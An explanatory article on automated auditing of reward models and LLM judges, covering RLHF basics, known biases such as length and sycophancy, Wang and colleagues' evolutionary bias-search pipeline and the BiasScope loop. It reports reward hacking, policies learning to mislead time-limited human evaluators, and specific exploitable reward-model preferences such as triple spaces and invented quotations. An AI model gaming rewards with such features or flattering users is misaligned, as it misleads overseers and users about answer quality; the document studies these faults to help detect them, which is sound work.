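# Automated Auditing of Reward Models: How Pipelines Find Biases and How Far Their Findings Can Be Trusted

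## What is a reward model, and why look for its biases?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A consistent error in the reward model can therefore change how the assistant behaves. For example, if the reward model scores answers higher because they are long, the assistant may learn to write long answers. Auditing a reward model means searching it for such errors. For years, people tested for one suspected error at a time. Since 2025, researchers have built automated audits in which language models propose possible errors, test them by experiment, and describe in plain words the ones that the experiments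 support.

### Training on pairs of responses

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with preference data. Each record holds a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better. The label doesn't have to come from a person. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three such datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In a Stack Exchange dataset, upvotes decided which answer counted as better. In RLCD, software wrote both responses and made one worse on purpose, for example by adding an instruction to be unhelpful.

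These records show which response won, never by how much. The reward model has to return a number all the same, and the bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Then:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)]))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a gap of 2.5 gives about 92%. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measured gaps of roughly these sizes in a highly ranked open reward model, about 0.4 for putting triple spaces between words and about 2.5 for inventing details about an event that never happened. Because only the difference counts, adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a reward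 of 7 means nothing until it is compared with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

Training adjusts the network's weights until the formula gives the recorded choices as high a probability as possible. The trained model still often disagrees with the recorded preferences. Singhal and colleagues' standard reward models picked the preferred response in 61.5% of evaluation pairs from WebGPT, 70% from Stack Exchange and 80% from RLCD, where guessing would get 50%.

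The second stage trains the assistant, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy's probabilities to raise this quantity:

R(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, but it does not rule this out.

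### Reward hacking, and the case for looking early

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards to separate what developers want from what a reward model measures. The oracle reward reflects what developers actually want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the judgment of a person with limited time, who may miss a subtle mistake or be swayed by a confident tone. The training reward, which the reward model gives, is a cheap, automatic imitation of that judgment, and it has the person's weaknesses as well as some of its own. Reward hacking happens when the policy raises the training reward without raising the oracle reward.

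It happens readily because the shortcut is usually easier than the real task. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Lists to Emojis* that putting a phrase in bold takes less learning than getting the phrase right. To test how little biased data it takes to create a preference for lists, they removed every response with a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two responses that differed only in list formatting, this model scored the list higher 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised the figure to 77.5%. Policies trained against reward models biased in this way used bold text and lists more often than the starting model, which already used both frequently.

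One reason to check the reward model for such habits, rather than wait for them to show up in the finished policy, is that it takes less computation. Scoring a few hundred test responses takes one pass of the reward model over each, whereas finding the flaw in a policy requires training the policy first. Even in a single academic experiment, reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), each training run needed about eight A100 processors for three days. If the fault lies in the reward model, the developer then has to repair it and train the policy again.

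Examining the reward model also helps with diagnosis. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) observe that when a trained agent misbehaves, its behaviour alone often doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to optimise a good reward. They also expect objectives to stay simpler than the strategies that capable systems use to reach them, which would make reward functions easier to understand than those strategies. That seems right for a goal like "get to the airport", but it is less obvious for a network with billions of weights that scores essays.

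Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some biases may never matter, because a policy learns only from text that it produces. If a policy never writes triple spaces, for example, a reward model's preference for them may have no effect. They would still audit for such biases because nobody can predict well which ones a policy will encounter during optimisation.

### Scalar reward models and LLM judges

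The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning that they take in one response and output one number. Many training and evaluation setups instead use an LLM judge, a general language model with a prompt that asks which of two responses is better, or how well one response meets a written list of criteria (a rubric). A judge can give reasons, and its owner can change its standards by editing the prompt, whereas changing what a scalar reward model rewards generally means retraining it. A judge that only picks winners does not show how strongly it prefers one response, so researchers report a win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response with some feature.

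A judge that follows a written rubric can still be an unsafe source of reward. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they should be corrected. They identified admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model on rubrics that stressed those values and, for comparison, on rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the rubrics that stressed the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement, even though no rubric called for flattery. The effect is modest and comes from one model and from values chosen to produce it; values drawn at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

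### Finding a bias by hand

An attribute is a feature, describable in words, that a response either has or lacks, such as "uses bullet lists". A bias is a scorer's consistent preference for an attribute that people do not want rewarded. To measure a bias, researchers build counterfactual pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the attribute.

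Zhang and colleagues used the simplest version of this method. They started with seven suspected biases (length, bold, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone). They then took responses containing one of these patterns and removed it, which gave them 200 pairs for each pattern they tested. A scorer unaffected by the pattern should choose each version about half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of three scorers chose the version with the pattern, counting ties as half.

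| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B (scalar) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B (scalar) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

The judge tends to favor every pattern. The scalar models are more idiosyncratic. They strongly favor bold text and penalize emojis just as strongly.

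Length is the known bias with the longest history. Earlier RLHF work had noticed that policies grow wordy and mostly attributed this to PPO, but Singhal and colleagues traced it mainly to the reward models. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) during training. When they compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, only 2% of the total gain in reward remained. They then trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for coming close to a target length. Language models simulating human annotators preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. Its answers averaged only 118 tokens, so a preference for long answers among the simulated annotators cannot fully explain this result. The preference data favored length only mildly, with the longer WebGPT answer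 preferred in 55.7% of pairs, yet the correlation between length and reward in the resulting reward model was 0.72.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first looked for sycophancy in the preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs on 23 features chosen in advance and fitted a regression to see which features predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. They then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and scored responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored a flattering answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure doesn't isolate a preference for flattery, because the plain corrections gave no explanation and the flattering answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, so the answers differed in detail and polish as well as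 honesty. The flattering answer usually lost to corrections that explained the error, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

It is now somewhat unclear how much of this comes from the human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and measured how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper answer. One large exception was invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, where the margin was 23.4 points.

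Persuasive but wrong answers are the most contested case. Wen and colleagues trained policies to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to check the output under time limits. Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the stories and 18.3 on the programs. Chandna and colleagues later examined the code and found that the reward model for the story task did not receive the story, and that the policy received a version cut so short that it could not have determined the answer in some 86 to 88% of cases. When they fixed both faults and used a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared in the one setting they re-ran. They did not repeat the human study, and they do not dispute the general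 risk. The original result is best read as an example of what happens when a scorer cannot check the facts, and it is a weak estimate of how often ordinary RLHF produces persuasive but wrong answers.

### What someone has to think of first

Each of these studies tested for biases that researchers already suspected, so it could find only those. A regression on 23 features, for example, ranks those 23 and gives no information about any others. The makers of OffsetBias built it from FsfairX using data designed to remove several known biases, but formatting was not one of them. As the table above shows, the new model's preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. A different group found this increase while testing for a different set of suspected biases.

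In 2020, before reward models for chat assistants were common, Michaud and colleagues had tried a different approach. They applied interpretability methods, which try to show how a network arrives at its output, to reward functions learned in simple games. In one game, an agent had to reach a goal square. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the input to which the output is most sensitive, suggested that the learned reward depended on something other than the agent reaching the goal. They guessed that the network returned 1 whenever no goal square was visible. In normal play, the agent covers the goal when it arrives, so this rule gives the same reward as the intended one. Tests on hand-made inputs supported the guess. The reward was close to 1 when the goal was deleted, and close to 0 when a second goal was added, even with the agent standing on the first. In the Atari game Seaquest,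 the learned reward relied on the score display.

The maps suggested hypotheses that the researchers had not already thought of, which the manual method does not do. But a person still had to look at each map, guess the rule and build the test. The maps also flagged changes that turned out to be harmless, since a policy trained on the faulty goal-square reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals. Michaud and colleagues warned that methods like theirs could give a false sense of security, because they can expose problems but are not guaranteed to. An automated audit that finds no problems can be misread in the same way.

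To improve on the manual method, an automated audit has to produce a description of the attribute in words, a measurement of its effect on the reward, and a reason to call it a fault. A developer can act on a description such as "scores invented quotations higher" across a whole dataset, whereas it is hard to generalise from a single odd response that wrongly scores well. The effect has to be measured by experiment, because an attribute that is common among high-scoring responses may not be what raises their scores. The reason is the hardest part to automate, because people like some lists, and agreeing with a user who is right is not a defect. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias when adding it raises the reward on average but an LLM judge, standing in for people, prefers the response that has it in fewer than half of the pairs. Because the judge may not match people's preferences,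 they also reviewed the remaining attributes by hand and dropped those they did not think people would object to.

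## How can a pipeline find a bias that nobody listed in advance?

Wang and colleagues' pipeline, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, searches for biases over five rounds. A language model looks at scored responses and suggests attributes that may raise the reward. The pipeline measures each suggestion by experiment, drops the weak ones and has a language model write variations on the rest. After the five rounds, the remaining attributes go through a stricter test on new prompts. An auditor needs only the reward model's inputs and outputs, not its weights or training data. Wang and colleagues audited Skywork-V2-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters that ranked first on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2 when they wrote the paper.

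### A definition that software can test

Wang and colleagues make an attribute A testable by pairing its description with a yes-or-no classifier. A(y) is 1 if response y has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. A language model usually does the classifying, but a simple text-matching rule is enough for an attribute such as containing a bulleted list.

In counterfactual pair i for prompt x, response y₁ⁱ has the attribute and response y₀ⁱ lacks it. The bias strength of reward model R toward A is the average difference in reward, where E means an average, first over the pairs for each prompt and then over prompts:

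R(A) = Eₓ Eᵢ [ R(x, y₁ⁱ) − R(x, y₀ⁱ) ]

For the LLM judge, J(x, y₁ⁱ, y₀ⁱ) is 1 if it prefers the response with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the other response. The average of these values is the judge win rate:

J(A) = Eₓ Eᵢ [ J(x, y₁ⁱ, y₀ⁱ) ]

In these terms, the criterion for a bias is

R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, because human judgments of so many pairs would be expensive. The formulas pick out attributes that one scorer favors and another disfavors, without reference to people. Wang and colleagues point out that the same method could compare any two models, even when neither is clearly better. Until someone reviews the results by hand, a "bias" is therefore a disagreement between Skywork-V2-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

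To produce each pair, the pipeline asks another language model, the rewriter, to add the attribute to a response with the smallest possible change. The rewriter must keep the length, style and tone about the same, and it must leave existing mistakes and harmful content alone unless the attribute requires a change. In one pair, the user asked whether a patch had secretly enabled a feature in the video game Elden Ring. The original response was one sentence explaining that the assistant couldn't verify this. The attribute was a short, uncited quotation from an official source, so the rewriter kept the sentence and added an invented quotation from the game's developer.

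Wang and colleagues use the original response as the version without the attribute, so the rewriter only has to make the version with it. This halves the rewriting compared with making both versions, and is reasonable because most sampled responses don't have the attributes in question. When an original already has the attribute, the two versions differ very little, and the pair tends to pull the measured bias strength toward zero.

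### Why the pipeline edits responses

There is a simpler definition that needs no editing. One could sample many responses, sort them by whether they have the attribute, and subtract one average reward from the other:

E[R(x, y) | A(y) = 1] − E[R(x, y) | A(y) = 0]

Wang and colleagues set this definition aside because it is hard to estimate in practice. Many attributes are so rare that a sample contains few or no examples. Triple spaces between words, for instance, appeared in 0.0% of the sampled responses they checked, which leaves nothing to average on one side of the subtraction.

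More data would solve that problem, but not a second fault in the simple definition. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a dataset in which responses with a negative tone also have more typos and sloppier formatting. Subtracting the average rewards mixes the effect of tone with the effects of typos and formatting, so tone could appear to have a large effect even if the reward model ignores it completely. An auditor needs an experiment to find out how the reward would change if only the tone changed.

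Editing gives a clean experiment only if the edit changes nothing else. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o, when they asked it to change one attribute of a response, nearly always corrected the typos as well. The difference in reward between the original and the rewrite then includes a bonus for better spelling. Their solution is to rewrite twice. Write Re(y, 1) for response y after the rewriter adds the attribute, and Re(Re(y, 1), 0) for the same text after the rewriter takes the attribute out again. They compare these two and ignore the original:

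R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Both texts have passed through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling and the bonus for it cancels. Reber and colleagues prove that this comparison gives the right answer on average if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect.

Wang and colleagues rewrite once and compare the result with the original, so their scores can contain side effects of this kind. To limit them, they give the rewriter strict instructions, bar proposals for attributes that would require major changes, and use rewriters from three companies in the final tests. Agreement among the three rewriters makes it less likely that one model's quirk caused the result, but it protects less against habits they share, such as tidying up grammar. *RewardExplainer*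 (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different check. It adds the attribute to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, then tests whether the reward rises in the first case and falls in the second. If tidier text alone raised the reward, the removal test would tend to expose it.

### From topics to a first list of candidates

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, and the search runs separately on each. Some topics are everyday uses of a chat assistant, such as debugging Python code, drafting a workplace email or asking what a dream means. Others seemed likely to produce interesting responses, such as requests for help with unethical behavior or questions about events that never happened. For each topic, one language model brainstorms concrete situations, and another writes several prompts that a user might send in each situation.

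Keeping the topics separate matters because a reward model's preferences can change from one kind of request to another. Wang and colleagues checked this with seven formatting features that earlier researchers had studied. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, Skywork-V2-8B preferred only one of the seven, bold text. On 64 prompts asking for everyday how-to guides, it also strongly preferred lists. A search over the broad mixture would have missed the preference for lists, though that preference may be reasonable in a how-to guide.

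Wang and colleagues used synthetic prompts because they had trouble extracting coherent, non-toxic topics with enough variety from public chat logs. These prompts may not resemble what real users ask. People also wrote the topics, so although nobody has to guess the bias in advance, the search still depends partly on their guesses about where to look.

Six open language models then answer the prompts. They are Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and they range from about one billion to 72 billion parameters. The pipeline picks among the six at random with equal probability and samples at a temperature of 1.0, which allows a good deal of variety. It discards any response still unfinished after 1,024 tokens, and Skywork-V2-8B scores the rest.

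Next, a language model receives several responses to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes attributes that might separate the top from the bottom. Wang and colleagues did not tell the model that the aim was to find biases in a reward model, because it might then fall back on biases described in its training data, such as a preference for length, and they wanted more varied suggestions.

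The pipeline also reverses the scores by subtracting each reward from the highest reward in the group, so rewards of 7, 4 and 1 would appear to the proposing model as 0, 3 and 6. It then prompts the proposing model for features that occur more often in the low-scoring responses, which are the ones that Skywork-V2-8B scored highest. This directs the proposing model to look for flaws in those responses. Without the reversal, it would be explaining why they are good, and it would probably suggest more attributes that people like too.

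Each suggestion has to be a single feature that could apply to other responses. The pipeline collects about 256 suggestions across many prompts, and a language model groups those with similar meanings. Wang and colleagues found that at this scale a language model grouped them more accurately than a comparison of embeddings, which represent each suggestion as a list of numbers. The pipeline keeps one suggestion from each group, for a starting population of 64.

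### Scoring, filtering and selection

The next step is an evolutionary algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates, selects the best of them and creates new ones by varying the survivors. It starts with 64 candidates and keeps 16 after each of the first four rounds, then 10 after the fifth.

Every round uses a fresh batch of prompts from the topic, 16 in the first round and 32 in each later one. GPT-5 mini, the only rewriter at this stage, adds each candidate attribute to responses in the batch, and the pipeline averages the changes in reward to get R(A). A filter then removes the weakest candidates before any pairs go to the judge, which saves money because judge calls are the pipeline's largest expense. A second filter uses the judge win rates of the remaining candidates.

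Both filters are lenient. The first removes the 40% of candidates with the lowest bias strength, but never one with a positive bias strength. If 70 out of 100 candidates lower the reward, the filter removes the worst 40 of those 70 and keeps the other 30, even though they also fail the definition of a bias. If only 25 lower the reward, it removes just those 25. The second filter similarly removes the 30% with the highest judge win rates, but never one with a win rate below 0.5. Together the filters leave at least 30% of the candidates.

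The pipeline then compares the surviving candidates on both scores using the Pareto frontier. It doesn't add the scores together because reward has no natural unit, so there is no obvious way to decide how many points of reward are worth one point of win rate. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate matches or beats it on both scores and does strictly better on at least one. Suppose attribute P has a bias strength of 2.0 and a win rate of 0.45, while attribute Q has 0.5 and 0.05. Both are on the frontier, because P has the larger effect on the reward and Q has the lower win rate with the judge. An attribute with 0.4 and 0.30 is off the frontier, because Q has a higher bias strength and a lower win rate.

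The frontier often has too few candidates to fill the places, so the pipeline selects all of them, finds the frontier of the remaining candidates, and repeats this until it has enough. If the last frontier has more candidates than there are places left, the pipeline selects those with the highest bias strength.

From the second round onward, a language model writes four variations of each of the 16 survivors. It receives the attribute's ancestry and the current population, along with the scores measured so far, so it can see which changes helped. The 16 parents stay in the pool and compete with their 64 variations. They don't keep their old scores, because the pipeline tests the whole pool again on the new prompts. In compact form, the search on one topic looks like this:

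```
Y ← responses to the topic's prompts from six models, scored by R
C ← 64 attributes proposed from ranked groups of Y, after clustering

for t = 1 to 5:
    if t > 1:
        C ← C plus 4 variations of each attribute in C
    merge attributes in C that mean the same thing
    draw new prompts (16 if t = 1, otherwise 32)

    measure R(A) for every A in C
    drop the lowest 40%, but keep every A with R(A) > 0

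    measure J(A) for every A still in C
    drop the highest 30%, but keep every A with J(A) < 0.5

    C ← the 16 attributes nearest the Pareto frontier (10 if t = 5)

return C
```

The ten candidates from each topic go on to validation, which uses prompts not used in the search. The pipeline adds Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast to GPT-5 mini as rewriters and pools the results from all three. To pass this stricter stage, a candidate must have R(A) above 0 and J(A) below 0.5, and both results must be statistically significant after correction for the number of candidates. Typically, zero to five attributes per topic pass. Wang and colleagues also removed duplicates during their manual review. With ten candidates from each of twenty topics, up to 200 attributes could enter validation, and 17 remained at the end, from seven of the topics.

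### From a typo to triple spaces

The strangest of the 17 is a preference for triple spaces between words, which the pipeline found on prompts asking for the assistant's opinion of political events or politicians. The ancestry of this preference shows why the early filters are so lenient.

| Step | What the rewriter adds | Judge win rate J(A) | Bias strength R(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small typos and misspellings | 0.06 | −0.40 |
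| 1 | Words that appear twice | 0.00 | −0.76 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| 3 | Three spaces in each gap | 0.03 | 0.41 |

One of the sampled responses happened to contain a typo, and the proposing model listed typographical errors as a candidate feature of highly rewarded responses. Typos did not explain the high scores, since the reward fell by 0.40 on average when the rewriter added them to other responses. The experiments are meant to catch such accidental associations, and a pipeline that kept only attributes with a positive effect would have dropped this one immediately.

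It survived selection for two reasons. The first filter removes at most 40% of the candidates, and enough of the others had lowered the reward even more. The judge also gave typos a win rate of only 0.06, so few candidates could beat this one on both scores.

The variation in the next step, repeated words, did even worse with the reward model, at −0.76. Since it survived, roughly 40% of the candidates in that round must have scored even lower, which suggests that most odd additions to a response lower the reward. But its judge win rate was 0.00, the lowest possible, so another candidate could displace it from the frontier only by matching that rate and earning a higher reward.

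The next variation changed repeated words to repeated spaces, and the bias strength jumped to 0.91. This was the first attribute in the line to meet the definition of a bias. Narrowing it from extra spacing to triple spaces reduced the bias strength to 0.41 and the win rate from 0.22 to 0.03. Neither version beats the other on both scores, so selecting from the frontier can keep both.

The fall from 0.91 to 0.41 is weak evidence of a real decline, because each step used a different batch of 32 prompts and averages over so few are noisy. On the final test set, which Wang and colleagues had held out until then, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.27 with GPT-5 mini as the rewriter, 1.20 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.00 with Grok 4.1 Fast. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version in about 2% of pairs with every rewriter. The search score of 0.41 therefore had the right sign but was too low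 by a factor of about three. A score that accurate is good enough for choosing which ideas to pursue, but a separate validation is necessary before anyone reports a number.

The effect of triple spaces also depended on the topic. Wang and colleagues later measured it on all 20 topics, and it ranged from +2.37 on prompts about conspiracy theories to −3.68 on requests to draft a workplace email. The plain average is about 0.07, so a search that mixed the topics would have shown almost no effect.

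No step in this line required anyone to suspect that spacing affects the reward. The proposing model could not have suggested triple spaces at the start, because the responses it read did not contain any. The pipeline arrived at triple spaces by varying a poor candidate, which it had only because of one typo.

### Deep search against one-shot search

Best-of-N is a simpler alternative to five rounds of selection. It proposes a large number (N) of attributes once and keeps the best. To find out whether the extra rounds help, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each proposed 320 attributes.

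| Search | Where the 320 attributes come from | Rounds of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, 4 variations each | 64 at the start, then 4 rounds of 16 × 4 | 5 |
| Depth 3, 8 variations each | 64 at the start, then 2 rounds of 16 × 8 | 3 |
| Depth 1 (best-of-N) | 64 at the start, plus 64 × 4 variations before any scoring | 1 |

The one-shot search also includes variations, but the language model writes them without scores to guide it. All three searches end with ten candidates per topic, which go through the same validation.

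Comparing the outputs takes some care, because a search could look productive by finding one bias and describing it in ten ways. Wang and colleagues devised a measure called diversity-adjusted bias strength (DABS). It starts with the validated attributes whose judge win rate is below some threshold and sorts them from the highest bias strength to the lowest. An embedding model turns each description into a vector eᵢ of length one, so that the inner product ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ is close to 1 when two descriptions have similar meanings. Then:

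DABS = Σᵢ R(Aᵢ) · (1 − max over j < i of ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩)

The strongest attribute counts in full, and each later one loses credit in proportion to its similarity to the closest attribute ranked above it. Suppose a search finds three attributes with bias strengths of 3, 2 and 1. If the second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, it contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the third's highest similarity to the other two is 0.3, it contributes 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. The total is 3.9, where a plain sum would give 6. Wang and colleagues calculated DABS for every judge threshold from 0 to 0.5, so the comparison doesn't depend on how strongly the judge has to dislike an attribute. It does depend on wording, because an embedding model can give a low similarity to two descriptions of the same preference, and both then earn credit.

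The five-round search did best, followed by the three-round search and then the one-shot search. Wang and colleagues saw the same order when they plotted the validated attributes by their two scores, and the trend was roughly consistent across topics. However, only six of the 20 topics produced any validated attributes, and because of the cost they ran each search only once. They write that firm conclusions would need more independent runs. In the ICML abstract, they describe the result as evidence that evolutionary iteration "outperforms" best-of-N search. In the abstract of a version on the site of another conference, ICLR, they claim only that iteration "provides benefits", which is more cautious and fits a single run better.

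Results seem to vary between runs, even with the same settings. The main search found triple spaces on prompts about politics. The deepest of the three searches in this comparison used the same settings, but politics was not among the six topics that produced results in the comparison. That would be unsurprising, since the triple-space finding began with one typo in one response.

Even if the advantage of the deep search is real, it may have more than one cause. The language model may write better variations because it can see what has worked. Repeated testing may also help. In the five-round search, a candidate from an early round keeps its place only if it does well on several batches of prompts, while the one-shot search picks its ten finalists from 320 candidates using one batch of 32 prompts. With that many candidates and so few prompts, some of the ten will have been lucky, and validation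 will reject them. The deep search also tests up to 11,264 combinations of an attribute and a prompt on the reward model before merging duplicates, compared with 10,240 for each of the other two searches, but the extra 10% seems too small to explain the result. One could separate the effect of better variations from that of repeated testing by giving the one-shot search several rounds of testing without any new variations.

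## How can the audited model's own mistakes guide the search?

Wang and colleagues' search learns mostly from average scores, which don't identify the responses that the reward model misjudged. Two other pipelines learn from individual cases. BiasScope collects the comparisons that an LLM judge gets wrong, prompts the judge to explain its choices, and looks for biases in the explanations. RewardExplainer generates possible reasons why a reward model scored one response above another, edits both responses to test each reason, and trains a language model on which reasons passed.

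### Using known biases to expose new ones

Researchers already had an automated way to test an LLM judge for biases they could name in advance. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) listed 12 such biases and measured each by modifying responses. The basic test takes two responses, one known to be better, and adds a suspect feature to the worse one. If the judge then picks the worse response, the feature may have caused the error.

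Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, built a loop around this test so that the list of biases can grow. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The loop needs two sets of pairs in which the better response is known. The search runs on RewardBench, which has 2,985 human-checked pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The final test runs on JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers to questions about general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. In each JudgeBench pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. One round works like this:

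1. A stronger language model, called the teacher, rewrites the worse response in each RewardBench pair to show a bias drawn at random from the current list.
2. The audited judge reads each pair, writes out its reasoning and picks a winner. The pipeline keeps the pairs in which it picked the worse response.
3. The judge gets its own reasoning back and explains its choice again in more detail.
4. The teacher reads the two responses, the judge's choice and both explanations. It decides whether a bias caused the mistake and, if so, gives the bias a name and a definition.
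5. The teacher compares the new biases with each other and with the list, and merges those that mean the same thing.
6. The teacher adds each remaining bias to all the wrong answers in JudgeBench. If the judge now makes more mistakes than it did on the original answers, the bias joins the list.

The next round draws from the longer list. The loop stops when a round adds nothing, or after four rounds.

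The teacher uses a list of known biases to induce mistakes, and the judge's explanations of those mistakes can reveal new biases. Suppose the list includes a weakness for authoritative phrasing, so the teacher adds "studies show" to a wrong answer. The judge picks that answer and cites its thoroughness. The teacher might then propose a preference for thorough-sounding answers, which was not on the list. If the teacher didn't exploit known biases, the judge would make fewer mistakes, and the teacher would have fewer explanations to work from.

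Step 6 is the only measurement in the loop. Write Err(D) for the share of JudgeBench pairs in which the judge picks the wrong answer, and Err(D_b) for the same share after the teacher has added bias b to the wrong answers. The pipeline keeps b if

Err(D_b) > Err(D)

Any increase, however small, is enough, so a bias can pass by chance. The teacher is instructed to keep the final answer word for word, so that a wrong answer stays wrong, and to keep the length about the same unless the bias concerns length.

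BiasScope compares the judge with an answer key, whereas Wang and colleagues compare a reward model with a second model that may itself be wrong. If the judge picks a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, that choice is a mistake whether or not people might like the answer.

### Results for seven judges

Lai and colleagues started with seven biases from earlier research. Three concern the response's length, sentiment and appeals to authority. Two concern labels, either the name of a well-known model or a note that someone has revised the text. The remaining two are a preference for information in certain positions and a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the conclusion is right. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judges were seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all open because running the whole loop on closed models would have cost too much.

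| Judge | Biases kept | Error on original pairs (%) | Average error with a bias added (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6 | 53.1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3 | 50.7 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9 | 51.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4 | 48.1 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7 | 52.5 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7 | 47.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9 | 42.7 | 5.8 |

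The average increase is 6.9 points. Guessing would give an error of 50%, so these are weak judges even on the original pairs. Four of the seven do worse than guessing when a typical bias is added.

For Qwen3-8B, the first round added nine biases, the second four, the third one and the fourth none. The largest effect came from "elaboration bias", a preference for extra detail, which raised the error from 36.7% to 46.8%. One of the 14 is length bias, which was already on the starting list, so the search found 13 new ones. Some of these overlap. For example, the merging step left "educational value bias" and "educational bias" separate, though both are preferences for detailed explanations over concise answers. "Numerical bias" is partly a tendency to make calculation errors, which is more a lack of ability than a preference for some feature of the text.

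Within the Qwen2.5 family, the number of biases found falls from 48 to 27 to 19 as the models get larger. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models judge more consistently. The number may also fall because a judge that makes fewer mistakes gives the teacher less material to read. The amount of material does matter. Lai and colleagues found 12 biases in Mistral-7B when they ran a single round on a quarter of RM-Bench, a benchmark of about 9,000 pairs, and 27 on the full benchmark. The largest Qwen2.5 model also had the biggest average increase in error of the three, so a short list of biases doesn't mean that a judge is hard to mislead.

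The number of biases found also depends on the teacher. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the loop kept 29 biases with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and nine with GPT-OSS-20B. Lai and colleagues argue that this is reassuring, because a weak teacher that introduced its own biases should have produced more spurious findings, yet the weak teacher produced fewer findings. But a weak teacher may be worse at naming and injecting biases of any kind. In either case, the count describes the combination of judge, teacher and dataset rather than the judge alone.

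Lai and colleagues also checked whether something other than the named biases could have caused the extra errors, such as the teacher accidentally correcting some of the wrong answers. GPT-OSS-120B compared the final answers in each pair and found that they matched in 8.5% of the rewritten pairs, up from 6.6% of the originals. That difference is too small to explain most of the increases in errors.

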